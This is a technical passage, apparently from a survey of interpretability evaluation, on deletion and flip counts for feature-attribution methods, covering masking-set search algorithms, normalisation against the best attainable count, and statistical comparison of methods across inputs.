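All times in the table are for a modified search, which keeps the undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks. This makes it easier to find inputs that change the class. On the same digit images, FaVeX found such inputs for 207 of about 457 pixels. Each of these 207 pixels can change the class when it varies together with the freed and undecided ones. Searches for masking sets have no undecided features, because a masked evaluation always gives a definite result.

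### Freeing many features from one set of bounds

Boumazouza and colleagues avoid most of the separate checks. Their method, FAME, computes linear bounds on the network's output. For each rival class $i$, these give a number $b_i$, which is negative if the bounds keep the rival behind the predicted class on the original input, and a number $c_{ij}$, the most that changing feature $j$ can add to the rival's lead. A group of features $B$ is safe to free if

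$$b_i + \sum_{j \in B} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

In an example from the paper, two rivals have $b_1 = -10$ and $b_2 = -20$, so the freed features may add at most 10 and 20. Three features would add 2, 7 and 3 to the first rival's lead and 8, 4 and 3 to the second's. FAME calculates what share of each limit a feature would use, takes the larger share, and greedily frees features starting with the one for which it is smallest. The third feature goes first, with 30%. Freeing the first feature next brings the totals to 5 and 11. The second feature stays fixed because freeing it would raise the first rival's total to 12, above the limit of 10.

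The bounds become loose when many features vary at once, so FAME computes them with a limit on how many may vary, frees a group of features, and recomputes them. On four small networks for digits and traffic signs, it was 1.6 to 25 times as fast as VeriX+. The largest gain was on the convolutional traffic-sign network, where it took 7.4 seconds instead of 185.

Its sets were smaller than those of VeriX+ on three of the four networks and 6% larger on the other. Because the bounds are approximate, these sets may contain unnecessary features. Removing them with an exact verifier raised the total time on the convolutional traffic-sign network to 138 seconds, still less than VeriX+ took.

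FAME also ran on a residual network for photographs, on which exact search timed out or ran out of memory. One round of bounds freed only about 5 of 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image. (For the complete method, which should free at least as many, the paper reports an average of only 241, so the two averages may cover different images.)

FAME requires access to the network's weights, so a tester who can only run the model cannot use it. Boumazouza and colleagues also describe a shortcut that such a tester can use. Under the monotone set condition, a feature that fails one check will fail every later check, when more features are free. The tester can therefore check each feature separately, in parallel, and settle all the failures at once.

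In the four-feature model at a threshold of one half, the tester would start from the fully masked input and restore each feature alone. Restoring A or B lifts the output to 0.6, so both stay masked. Restoring C or D alone does not lift it above one half, but restoring both might, so the tester has to check them together. The output with both restored is 0.4, so the search ends after two rounds and five evaluations. The one-by-one pass takes four evaluations but has to run them in sequence.

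### Size against time for three searches

Hadad and colleagues compared three ways of finding circuits in the digit classifier, using 50 images and the same kind of proof for each check. The searches differ greatly in the number of checks:

- Binary search looks for a single cut-off in a fixed order and needs about 5 checks for 31 neurons.
- One-by-one search needs 31.
- Hitting-set search, which tested every group of up to three neurons, needs up to 4,991.

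Over the first ten minutes, binary search finished first but found the largest circuits. One-by-one search took longer and found smaller ones. Hitting-set search was the slowest and gradually approached the smallest possible size.

Unlike the batch search in VeriX+, this binary search never returns to the features beyond its cut-off, so it needs few checks but leaves many unnecessary parts. Hitting-set search gains most from extra processors, because checks on groups of the same size are independent. With a limit of 30 seconds per check, 4,991 checks could take almost 42 hours on one processor. Hadad and colleagues used 14 processors and report that the time fell almost in proportion, which would cut the maximum to about 3 hours.

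### Choosing a search

The next table gives the number of checks for 1,024 features, assuming that a check fails whenever the search frees a feature that matters and that the search can free all the other features together.

| Features that matter | One by one | Batch | QuickXplain | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 1,024 | 20 | 11 | 21 |
| Every eighth (8, 16, …) | 1,024 | 895 | 766 | 1,030 |
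| The last 512 | 1,024 | 769 | 1,023 | 523 |
| Every second (2, 4, …) | 1,024 | 1,535 | 2,046 | 1,034 |
| All | 1,024 | 1,535 | 2,046 | 1,034 |

For masking sets, the features that matter are those that have to stay masked. If the tester expects only a few per cent of the starting set to stay masked, batch search works best, with QuickXplain as an alternative if the order is poor. If a larger share will stay masked and the order is good, the hybrid saves the most checks. The hybrid is also safest when the share is unknown, because in the table it never needs more than 10 extra checks compared with the one-by-one pass. If most features will stay masked, one-by-one search is simplest and about as fast as any other method.

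The share of masked features that a search restores depends on the model and the starting point. A search that starts with every feature masked usually restores most of them, which favours testing them in groups. A search that starts by masking only the top $K$ features of a good ranking masks few unnecessary features, so most attempts to restore one fail and one-by-one search is better.

How much the choice of search matters depends on how long each check takes. At 0.01 seconds per check, a one-by-one pass over 1,024 features takes about ten seconds. With a diffusion fill-in that takes 4 seconds per image, the same pass takes more than an hour, while a search that needs 20 checks takes 80 seconds.

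On parallel hardware, one-by-one search works well when there are many inputs, because the tester can run the next check for every input in the same batch. For a single input, it is better to check every feature separately in the first round and then search only among those that passed. Hitting-set search needs many more checks, but it is worth using if the tester has many processors and needs a lower bound on the size of the smallest masking set.

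## Comparing a count with the best attainable one

The tester can also use the searches in the last two sections to judge deletion counts. A count of 12 could come from a perfect ranking of an input on which no 11 features are enough, or from a poor ranking of an input on which two are enough. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs the lowest count that any ranking of that input can reach.

### Why counts differ between models

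Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, separate the quality of a ranking from the behaviour of the model with four toy models. Each takes four binary features and outputs 1 when all of them are 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4,$$

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4).$$

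Here $\lor$ gives 1 if at least one of its two features is 1, and $\land$ gives 1 only if both are. Masking sets a feature to 0. The paper scores an order of masking by the average drop in the output along the whole deletion curve,

$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl[F(0) - F(k)\bigr],$$

and works out the lowest and highest values that any order can produce. The table adds the lowest and highest deletion counts at a threshold of one half.

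| Model | Possible average drops | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 to 0.75 | 2 to 3 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 to 0.90 | 1 to 4 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 to 0.60 | 2 to 4 |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 to 0.925 | 1 to 3 |

The first two models are linear, so the correct ranking follows the weights. That ranking has a count of 2 on $f_1$ and 1 on $f_2$, because $f_2$ takes most of its output from a single feature. The other two models contain interactions between features. Halving $f_3$ requires masking both $x_1$ and $x_2$, while masking either one halves $f_4$. The best possible count is therefore 2 for $f_1$ and $f_3$, and 1 for $f_2$ and $f_4$.

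This matters most when someone compares models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared average drops across models without allowing for the limits, and they suspect that flip counts have the same problem. The earlier comparison of two ways of training attention could have it too, because one of the models may rely on fewer words.

### Searching for the best order

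Twelve features have $12!$ orders, or about 479 million. Edin and colleagues tried every order for texts of up to 12 words, but there is a much cheaper exact method. The output depends only on the set of masked features, not on the order in which the tester masked them. Let $h(S)$ be the output after masking the set $S$, and let $V(S)$ be the lowest total output along any path that masks the features of $S$ one by one. Then $V(\emptyset) = 0$ and

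$$V(S) = h(S) + \min_{i \in S} V(S \setminus \{i\}).$$

Working up from small sets to the full one finds the best order in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ evaluations for 12 groups of features and about a million for 20.

Longer inputs call for an approximation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search, which builds many orders side by side and keeps only the $B$ most promising:

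```
beam = {empty order}
repeat d times:
    extend each order in the beam by every feature it lacks
    add the output on the newly masked input to its running total
    keep the B orders with the lowest totals
return the order with the lowest total
```

The search takes at most $B \cdot d(d+1)/2$ evaluations. With a beam width of $B = 1$, it is greedy addition, continued until every feature is masked. On the four-feature model from the earlier sections, a beam width of 1 or 2 returns the order C, D, A, B, with a total of 1.95. A width of 3 returns A, B, C, D, with a total of 1.55, the lowest possible. Masking A alone has no effect, so a narrow beam discards it before the search can test masking A and B together.

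Zhou and Shah tested the method on a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews, whose sentences average 19 words. They searched for word orderings that score well on two tests at once, removing the top words and keeping only the top words. Removing the top words produced an average drop of 0.740 with a beam width of 100, 0.682 with LIME, 0.612 with SHAP and 0.218 with random orderings. A beam width of one reached 0.717 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME and 4.37 seconds for a beam width of 100.

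When words were removed in the order ranked by beam search, the predicted class changed after 25.2% of the sentence was gone, compared with 28.1% for LIME's ranking and 36.1% for SHAP's. The gap between beam search and LIME is about half a word in a 19-word sentence. LIME's flip count may be further than that from the best possible one, because the beam search did not optimize for early flips.

### Near-optimal orders for images

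Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, look for the best order of square image patches. Their program, TRACE, uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random order, then repeatedly swaps two patches and recomputes the score. It keeps every swap that improves the score and some that worsen it, which helps it escape orders that no single swap can improve. The chance of keeping a swap that worsens the score shrinks with each step.

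TRACE was compared with the optimum on images divided into 16 patches, by trying every set of patches to find the best one to mask at each size. No single order can beat these sets at any size, and an order can match them all only if they are nested. TRACE's curves nearly coincided with this bound, so the best sets on these images must have been close to nested, at least in their effect on the output. The same 65,536 evaluations would have given the exact optimum through the recursion above.

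They also try to prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, using the travelling salesman problem. The proof has a gap, because the cost of a tour depends on which city comes last, while the model's output depends only on the set of masked patches. The conclusion still holds, because if a model counts the edges of a graph that have no masked endpoint, finding the best order means solving the min-sum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

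For their main comparison, Wang and Wang used 49 patches and the ResNet-18 classifier. They scored each method by subtracting the top-down area from the bottom-up area, as in the symmetric relevance gain.

| Method | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.2 | 0.005 |
| Greedy search from the bottom | 27.1 | 0.7 |
| TRACE, 100 steps | 28.4 | 4.1 |
| TRACE, 5,000 steps | 31.7 | 200.6 |

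Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, scored highest of the eight existing methods tested, reaching about half of the attainable score. Greedy search needs 1,225 evaluations for 49 patches. The long TRACE run needs almost half a million evaluations because each step recomputes both curves.

### What changed after normalising

Edin and colleagues rescale the average drop so that the worst order of an input scores 0 and the best scores 1:

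$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}.$$

Beam search finds both limits, running once for the highest total drop and once for the lowest. (One printed version of the formula subtracts the wrong limit in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the correct one.) The study covered twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. An average drop of 0.25 is therefore close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

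Normalising often changed the order of the models but left the order of the methods mostly unchanged. The next table gives the rank correlation between the orders before and after normalising, for masking from the top. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Order of models | Order of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 |
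| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Large differences between models remained after normalising. On long Yelp reviews, the method DecompX scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB film reviews. Since each score is relative to the best attainable for that model, DecompX seems to rank words less well for the RoBERTa model.

Finding the limits with a beam of 5 took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a fast graphics processor. A beam of 5 was wide enough for every dataset except AG News, which needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suggest that some words in AG News have an effect only when they are removed together, like A and B in the four-feature model. They recommend doubling the beam until the limits stop changing.

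### Normalising a deletion count

The same idea works for a count, and it costs less because only one threshold matters. The lowest attainable count, $K_{\text{best}}$, is the size of the smallest masking set. For the highest, let $m$ be the size of the smallest sufficient set. Under the monotone set condition, a ranking that puts the $m$ features of such a set last stays above the threshold until it masks the first of them, and no ranking can hold out longer. So

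$$K_{\text{worst}} = d - m + 1, \qquad K_{\text{norm}} = \frac{K_{\text{worst}} - K}{K_{\text{worst}} - K_{\text{best}}}.$$

For $f_1$, two features are enough to keep the output above one half, so $K_{\text{worst}} = 4 - 2 + 1 = 3$, as in the first table.

The worst ranking is an odd reference point, since nobody would use it. The average count of random rankings, $K_{\text{rand}}$, is more informative, and a test with a random control already provides it:

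$$Q = \frac{K_{\text{rand}} - K}{K_{\text{rand}} - K_{\text{best}}}.$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average, a perfect one scores 1, and a ranking that scores below 0 is worse than chance. In the four-feature model, the lowest attainable count at one half is 2, and random rankings average 3.33. The Shapley ranking scores 1 and the one-at-a-time ranking scores −0.5.

For an image with 100 superpixels, greedy addition up to a set of ten and a restoring pass together take 965 evaluations. Using binary search on twenty random rankings adds at most 140 more if their curves are monotone. The tester can reuse these results for every attribution method on that image.

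If the search misses the smallest set, $K_{\text{best}}$ comes out too high and every ranking looks better than it is. A lower bound from the sufficient sets limits the error. Suppose a ranking has a count of 12, random rankings average 40, the smallest known masking set has eight features, and the lower bound is five. Then $Q$ lies between $28/35 = 0.80$ and $28/32 = 0.875$.

Normalising never changes the order of rankings on a single input, but it can change the order of methods when their scores are averaged over inputs. Suppose methods P and Q have counts of 2 and 4 on one image, where the best count is 2 and random rankings average 6. On a second image their counts are 200 and 190, the best is 100 and random rankings average 500. The raw means are 101 for P and 97 for Q, so Q leads. The normalised means are 0.875 for P and about 0.64 for Q, so P leads, because the second image no longer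 dominates the average. If the best and random counts are equal, the tester cannot use the input to tell good rankings from bad ones and should leave it out.

### A task with a known optimum

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoids searching a trained model for the optimum by hand-setting the weights of small LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. The task is to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with other letters allowed in between. The string "aacb" matches because an a comes before the b, and deleting the b alone removes the match.

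Two networks solve the task perfectly, one by counting letters and pairs and the other by simulating an automaton with a few states. Both give the same answer for every string, so the optimum is the same for both. Over 100 strings, the optimum averaged 42.7% of the letters, while random deletion averaged 96.1% because even a few leftover letters usually contain one of the pairs. Hao deleted the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. The table gives the share each method deleted and, in brackets, the value of $Q$ computed from these averages.

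| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% (0.91) | 94.9% (0.02) |
| One-at-a-time masking | 61.8% (0.64) | 52.6% (0.81) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% (0.60) | 96.0% (0.00) |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% (0.57) | 96.0% (0.00) |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% (−0.03) | 96.0% (0.00) |

Deleting 47.5% of a string is close to the best possible result, though it would look mediocre without the optimum for comparison. The table also shows that a method can be nearly perfect on one network and useless on another that computes the same function. Three methods gave a nonzero score only to the last letter when explaining the automaton's answer, so they could hardly beat random deletion.

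Deleting a letter always leaves a valid string, so these networks are never given unfamiliar inputs, and the best ranking's score doesn't depend on how the model handles them. This may not be true for photographs and ordinary text.

### Using the optimum as the explanation

If a score measures the quality of an explanation, the ranking with the best score should be the best explanation. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts the score would use LIME instead of searching for the optimum directly. Wang and Wang are more wary. They point out that every metric has an optimal explanation, and ask whether that explanation is the one we want.

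Møller and colleagues start from the assumption that good deletion and insertion curves are desirable and train a network to produce them. Their method, Ra-NEM, adds a second network to a frozen image classifier. The second network reads the classifier's internal representations and gives every pixel a score. In each training step, the program:

1. draws a number $k$ at random and adds random noise to the scores, so that training explores different rankings;
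2. keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise;
3. runs the classifier and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

Because $k$ is chosen uniformly at random, the average result over many steps is the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top $k$ pixels is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the program computes gradients as if each pixel faded in smoothly around the cut-off. Training on 10,000 images took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. A trained network takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

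Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to optimise both curves directly some months before Møller and colleagues, who knew of no earlier method that did so. They replace pixel sorting with a smooth approximation. To discourage shortcuts that depend on single pixels, they rank whole regions during training and keep changing the grid size.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM had the highest average score, computed as the insertion area minus the deletion area. It came first on three of four classifiers:

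| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came fifth of nine on VGG16. RISE found much better rankings there, so Ra-NEM's scores cannot stand in for the best attainable ones. Møller and colleagues attribute its failures to predicting a ranking without trying any masks on the given image.

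With Ra-NEM, setting 16.8% of the pixels to zero changed ResNet-50's predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the shares were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. Ra-NEM's attributions changed less than those of any other method when the input was slightly noisy. They had almost no correlation (0.051) with the attributions for a classifier with random weights, so they depend on what the classifier has learned and do not merely outline objects.

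### Evidence or disruption

The objection is that an optimised ranking may find whichever masks disrupt the model's output most. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a model's output on unfamiliar masked inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. An explanation based on those outputs then reflects these factors as well as what the model learned from data. They propose including masked inputs in training, as Madsen and colleagues later did.

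Most of Ra-NEM's checks do not address this objection. A ranking that exploits a classifier's weaknesses would pass the random-weights test, because it would also change when the classifier's weights do. One of the smaller experiments gives better evidence. Møller and colleagues trained a version for ConvNeXt with noise as the only replacement, then tested it with blur and zeros, which it had never seen. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the full version and above every other method. A ranking that depended on the quirks of one replacement should have done much worse, since the optimum can change with the replacement value, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models.

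A more direct test is to train the model on masked text, so that masked inputs are familiar to it. On the 500 shortest sentences of a film-review dataset, Hase and colleagues searched exhaustively for the words whose removal lowered the predicted probability most. The best possible drop averaged 56.3 percentage points for ordinary models and 49.3 for models trained on masked text, about an eighth less. But exhaustive search's lead over LIME shrank only from 3.9 points to 3.5, so unfamiliar inputs had inflated both scores by similar amounts.

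Zhou and Shah tested whether beam search finds planted evidence. They randomised the labels of the reviews, added words that revealed the new labels and trained a model on these reviews. When the additions were single words, beam search and LIME both ranked all of them at the top. When one class received an added sentence, 92% of beam search's top-ranked words were planted, against 84% of LIME's. When both classes received one, the figures were 67% and 72%. A ranking that merely disrupted the model would not find planted words this reliably, but the best deletion score did not guarantee the best recovery.

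The case for disruption is much stronger for images divided into small features. Wang and Wang optimised orders separately for masking from the top and from the bottom, then tested each in the other direction. If an order ranks patches correctly by importance, masking the lowest-ranked ones first should lower the output only slowly. For orders optimised from the top, the output fell quickly in that test too, so the supposedly unimportant patches also mattered. Orders optimised from the bottom passed the reverse test. With only 16 large patches, even the orders optimised from the top picked out meaningful parts of the image.

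A deletion count masks the highest-ranked pixels first, so the smallest masking set is vulnerable to this problem. Ra-NEM is less vulnerable because its training rewards pixels that preserve the output. Its low flip counts therefore mean it passes a reverse test of the same kind.

But preserving the output does not rule out exploitation either. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve separately for each image and obtained the highest insertion scores of any method they tried. The same procedure could make classifiers assign the target class to an entirely black image, which contains no evidence for any class. They then switched off internal channels in two convolutional networks. For each intact image, they switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the probability most, until the probability fell below half its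 original value. The channels switched off form a greedy masking set at a threshold of one half.

They measured the insertion score again with those channels still off. The optimised rankings kept about 79% to 82% of it, although switching off the same channels had reduced the intact image's probability by more than half. The network was evidently reaching the right class from the selected pixels by a different route from the one it takes on the whole photograph. To prevent this, Zhang and McMillan block any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. Rankings found this way again depended on the original channels, and their insertion scores were somewhat lower but still high.

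Møller and colleagues did not run this test on Ra-NEM. Because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in one pass, it has less opportunity to use tricks specific to a single image, but a network trained on thousands of images could still learn a weakness that they share. Switching off the same channels and repeating the insertion test would show whether it has learned one.

The best attainable count, $K_{\text{best}}$, is most credible for normalising other counts on short texts, on images with a few dozen large patches, and on models trained with masks. Even in these cases, the tester should also mask features in the reverse of the optimal order, starting with the lowest-ranked. If the output collapses at once, $K_{\text{best}}$ measures how easily masking disrupts the model, and dividing by it would penalise rankings for being faithful. It is then safer to report the raw count alongside the random average.

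## Comparing attribution methods by their counts

A count from one input is weak evidence about an attribution method, since a method can rank the words of one text well and those of another badly. To compare methods, the tester has to combine counts from many inputs. The choices made in combining them can change which method ranks first as easily as the choice of threshold can.

### The same inputs, and their length

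A comparison should use the same inputs, model, threshold and replacement value for every method. Counts vary so much between inputs that a method tested on easier inputs would gain an advantage unrelated to its quality.

Long inputs also tend to have larger counts, so testers usually divide each count by the number of features they were allowed to mask. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, studied systems that decide whether a software test should expect an error. They replaced top-ranked tokens with a placeholder until the system no longer predicted an error. They never replaced the last five tokens, because tokens near the end tend to get high scores in language models whatever their content. The median flip count was 4 for the system TOGLL, or 2.4% of the replaceable tokens, and 198 for the larger system Doc2OracLL, or 90%.

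Dividing counts by text length can change the order of the methods' means, as normalising by the best attainable count can. Suppose method P has a count of 2 on a 10-word text and 50 on a 500-word text, while method Q has counts of 4 and 45 on the same texts. Q has the lower mean count (24.5 against 26), but P has the lower mean share of words (15% against 24.5%). A report should therefore give both the mean count and the mean share.

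### Random and reversed rankings

A share of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing the share that a random ranking of the same input needs. A second control is to mask features in reverse order, from the bottom of the ranking up. A good ranking should reach the threshold with fewer features masked than a random one, and its reverse should need more. In the four-feature model at a threshold of one half, reversing the Shapley ranking raises its count from 2 to 4, while reversing the one-at-a-time ranking lowers its count from 4 to 2.

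For images, a random ranking can be a misleading control. It masks scattered pixels, and this speckle disrupts a classifier more than a smooth patch of the same size does, so the predicted class tends to change early. That makes a random ranking hard to beat when masking from the top and easy to beat when masking from the bottom. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) therefore uses attributions that the same method made for other images as the control. These have the same texture as the real attribution but no connection to the image being masked. The test masks pixels until the class changes and records how much of the image signal (the overall size of the pixel values) has been removed by then.

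Without this control, all the methods looked alike on the network VGG-16, because removing about 4% of the signal from the top changed the class with every method's ranking. Differences between the methods appeared when they were compared with borrowed attributions. The best ranking needed 8 percentage points less signal removed from the top to change the class than the borrowed attributions did, and 15 points more could be removed from the bottom without changing it.

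A third control replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* did this with its route-planning networks. Altering the top-scored stop changed the decision in 47% to 49% of steps with trained weights, and still did so in 12% to 27% with random weights. The log-probability of the original decision fell by 6.2 to 7.7 with trained weights but did not fall noticeably with random ones. An untrained network probably has almost no preference between stops, so a tiny change can flip its decision. A low flip count can therefore result from a close decision alone.

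### Inputs that never reach the threshold

Some inputs have no count, for one of two reasons. The first is that the model's output stays above the threshold, or its class stays the same, however many features the tester masks. This depends mainly on the model and the replacement value, so it usually affects all methods on the same inputs. *Is Attention Interpretable?* drops these inputs, while Chan et al. and Crothers et al. assign them a share of 100%.

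If the same inputs lack a count under every method, the methods rank in the same order whether those inputs are dropped or scored as 100%, but scoring them as 100% shrinks the gaps. Suppose 35% of inputs never flip, and two methods need to mask an average of 20% and 30% of the tokens on the rest. Scoring the inputs that never flip as 100% raises the means to 48% and 54.5%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6.5.

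The other reason is that the tester stops after a fixed budget. In this case the missing counts do depend on the ranking, and both treatments can reverse a comparison. The next table gives counts for three methods on five texts of 100 tokens, with a budget of 30.

| Method | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 12 | Over 30 | Over 30 |
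| R | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | Over 30 |

Q is worse than P on every text, and R is better than P on four of the five. The summaries disagree:

| Summary | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, missing counts dropped | 13.6 | 8.0 | 7.75 |
| Mean, missing counts scored as 100 | 13.6 | 44.8 | 26.2 |
| Median, missing counts placed above 30 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Dropping the missing counts puts Q ahead of P because it removes the texts on which Q failed. Counting them as the full text length puts R behind P because of a single text. If R had reached the threshold on that text after 35 tokens, its true mean would be 13.2, lower than P's. Using only the three texts that all methods completed would rank the methods sensibly, but the ranking would describe only the easy texts.

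Statisticians call such counts censored because we know only that they exceed the budget. We can still compute the median over all inputs as long as more than half of the counts are known. The tester should therefore report this median for each method, along with the share of inputs without a count. A plot of the share of inputs that have reached the threshold after each number of masked features is better still, because it is exact up to the budget and doesn't require inventing values for the missing counts.

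Hossain and colleagues ranked the tokens for TOGLL by scores computed either at the network's input or at its sixth layer, and stopped masking after 30 tokens. Of 19,805 predictions, 96.9% flipped with the sixth-layer ranking and 77.4% with the input ranking. Among the predictions that flipped, the median counts were 4 for the sixth-layer ranking and 11 for the input ranking. Counting the rest as over 30 barely changes the sixth-layer median, but it raises the input median to about the 65th percentile of the counts for flipped predictions. The true gap between the rankings is therefore wider than 4 against 11.

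For Doc2OracLL, almost no predictions flipped with a budget of 30, so they raised it to 500. Because their search used a fast one-token test instead of full text generation, they also checked a sample of the TOGLL predictions that had not flipped. Full generation disagreed with the fast test in 17 of 200 cases with the sixth-layer ranking, so the fast test can also account for some of the "never flipped" results.

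### Paired differences

If every method is tested on the same inputs, the tester can subtract one method's count from another's on each input, which removes the large differences between inputs. The tester can still tell which count is lower when one is missing, because a count of 28, for example, is lower than any count over 30. The comparison is undecided only when both counts are missing.

The simplest summary is the number of wins, losses and ties. In the example, R beats P on four texts and loses on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so five texts are far too few to show that R is better. *Is Attention Interpretable?* counts wins over whole test sets. For every model it tested that had an encoder, ranking by gradient flipped the decision sooner than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

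Gevaert and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which orders the paired differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. It does not require the counts to be normally distributed, which they rarely are. They first compare each method with a random ranking and report the median difference. They then compare the promising methods with each other and report the share of images on which each performs better.

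This share can show whether a method that takes more computation is worth using. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging many runs of a faster method, DeepLIFT. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most measures. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images.

An attribution method can beat random order on average, with a small p-value, and still do worse on some inputs. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), masking in attribution order changed the forecasts for 30 grocery products faster than masking in random order did. The average gap between the two curves was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.00003, but the standard deviation of the gap across products was 0.24. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution would do worse than random on nearly one product in five. Kechyn therefore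 claims that the method is faithful across many products, but not that every explanation is.

### Telling real attributions from random ones

Careful statistics cannot fix a measure that responds to something other than faithfulness. Chan and colleagues call the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two attributions above the other its diagnosticity. They estimated it for six measures, drawing 8,000 of their pairs of real and random attributions for each of three datasets and two models. The real attributions came from LIME, one-at-a-time masking, gradients or Integrated Gradients. Chan and colleagues also counted model evaluations per text.

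| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens until a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Flip after the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Correlation compares each token's score with the effect of removing that token alone, and monotonicity compares the scores with the output along the deletion curve. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which best separate real scores from random ones and need few evaluations.

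The percentages are not error rates, because some real attributions may be no better than random scores. If that were true of 10% of the pairs, even a perfect measure would score about 90%. Chan and colleagues prove that the resulting error in diagnosticity is no larger than the share of such pairs.

Ties count as failures, and they are a bigger problem for the flip share because both attributions score 100% whenever a text never flips. The study does not report how many pairs tied, but if a fifth of BERT's did, the flip share would have scored the real attribution as better in 84.5% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a success would then bring its score to 77.6%, slightly above that of comprehensiveness. The flip share also did best on the longest texts, the IMDB film reviews, with 72.0% for BERT and 70.7% for the convolutional network. Long texts allow more distinct counts, which should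 make ties rarer. The flip share's low score may therefore reflect the inputs that never flip more than those that do.

The objection about computation is easier to answer. The IMDB reviews averaged 193 tokens, and scanning for a flip took 79 evaluations per review. A binary search would take about nine, but it might return a later flip instead of the first.

The six measures do not include a deletion count at a fixed threshold fraction. Such a count uses the probability, as comprehensiveness does, but reduces the curve to one whole number, so its diagnosticity is probably between those of comprehensiveness and the flip share. A tester can measure its diagnosticity by repeating the experiment on the model in question.

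Beating random scores is also an easy test, and a measure that passes it may still fail to separate two decent methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead creates pairs of good and bad explanations by editing the model, and extends diagnosticity from feature scores to explanations in words.

### Agreement between measures

Gevaert and colleagues computed rank correlations between more than a dozen measures, including the flip count, for their 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets. They found that most correlations between different measures were low, although the measures should agree if they all captured faithfulness. They conclude that the measures capture different properties of an attribution, and that no set of measures is best for every dataset.

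Changing the replacement value within one measure had less effect. For flip counts on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.81 between the mean colour and a blur, 0.83 between the mean colour and random values, and 0.70 between the blur and random values. Gevaert and colleagues therefore call different replacements largely redundant and advise choosing one in advance. This seems to contradict Picard and colleagues, who found that changing the replacement value could change the ranking of the methods.

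The two results are compatible, because the correlations compare images. For each method, they show whether the images with high scores on one measure also have high scores on another, and the study then averages over methods. Suppose the counts on three images are as follows:

| Replacement | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 10, 100, 1,000 | 12, 120, 1,200 |
| Blur | 15, 150, 1,500 | 11, 110, 1,100 |

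For both methods, the correlation between counts under the two replacements is 1, yet P does better than Q on every image with the mean colour and worse on every image with the blur. A high correlation between replacements is therefore no reason to compare methods using only one of them.

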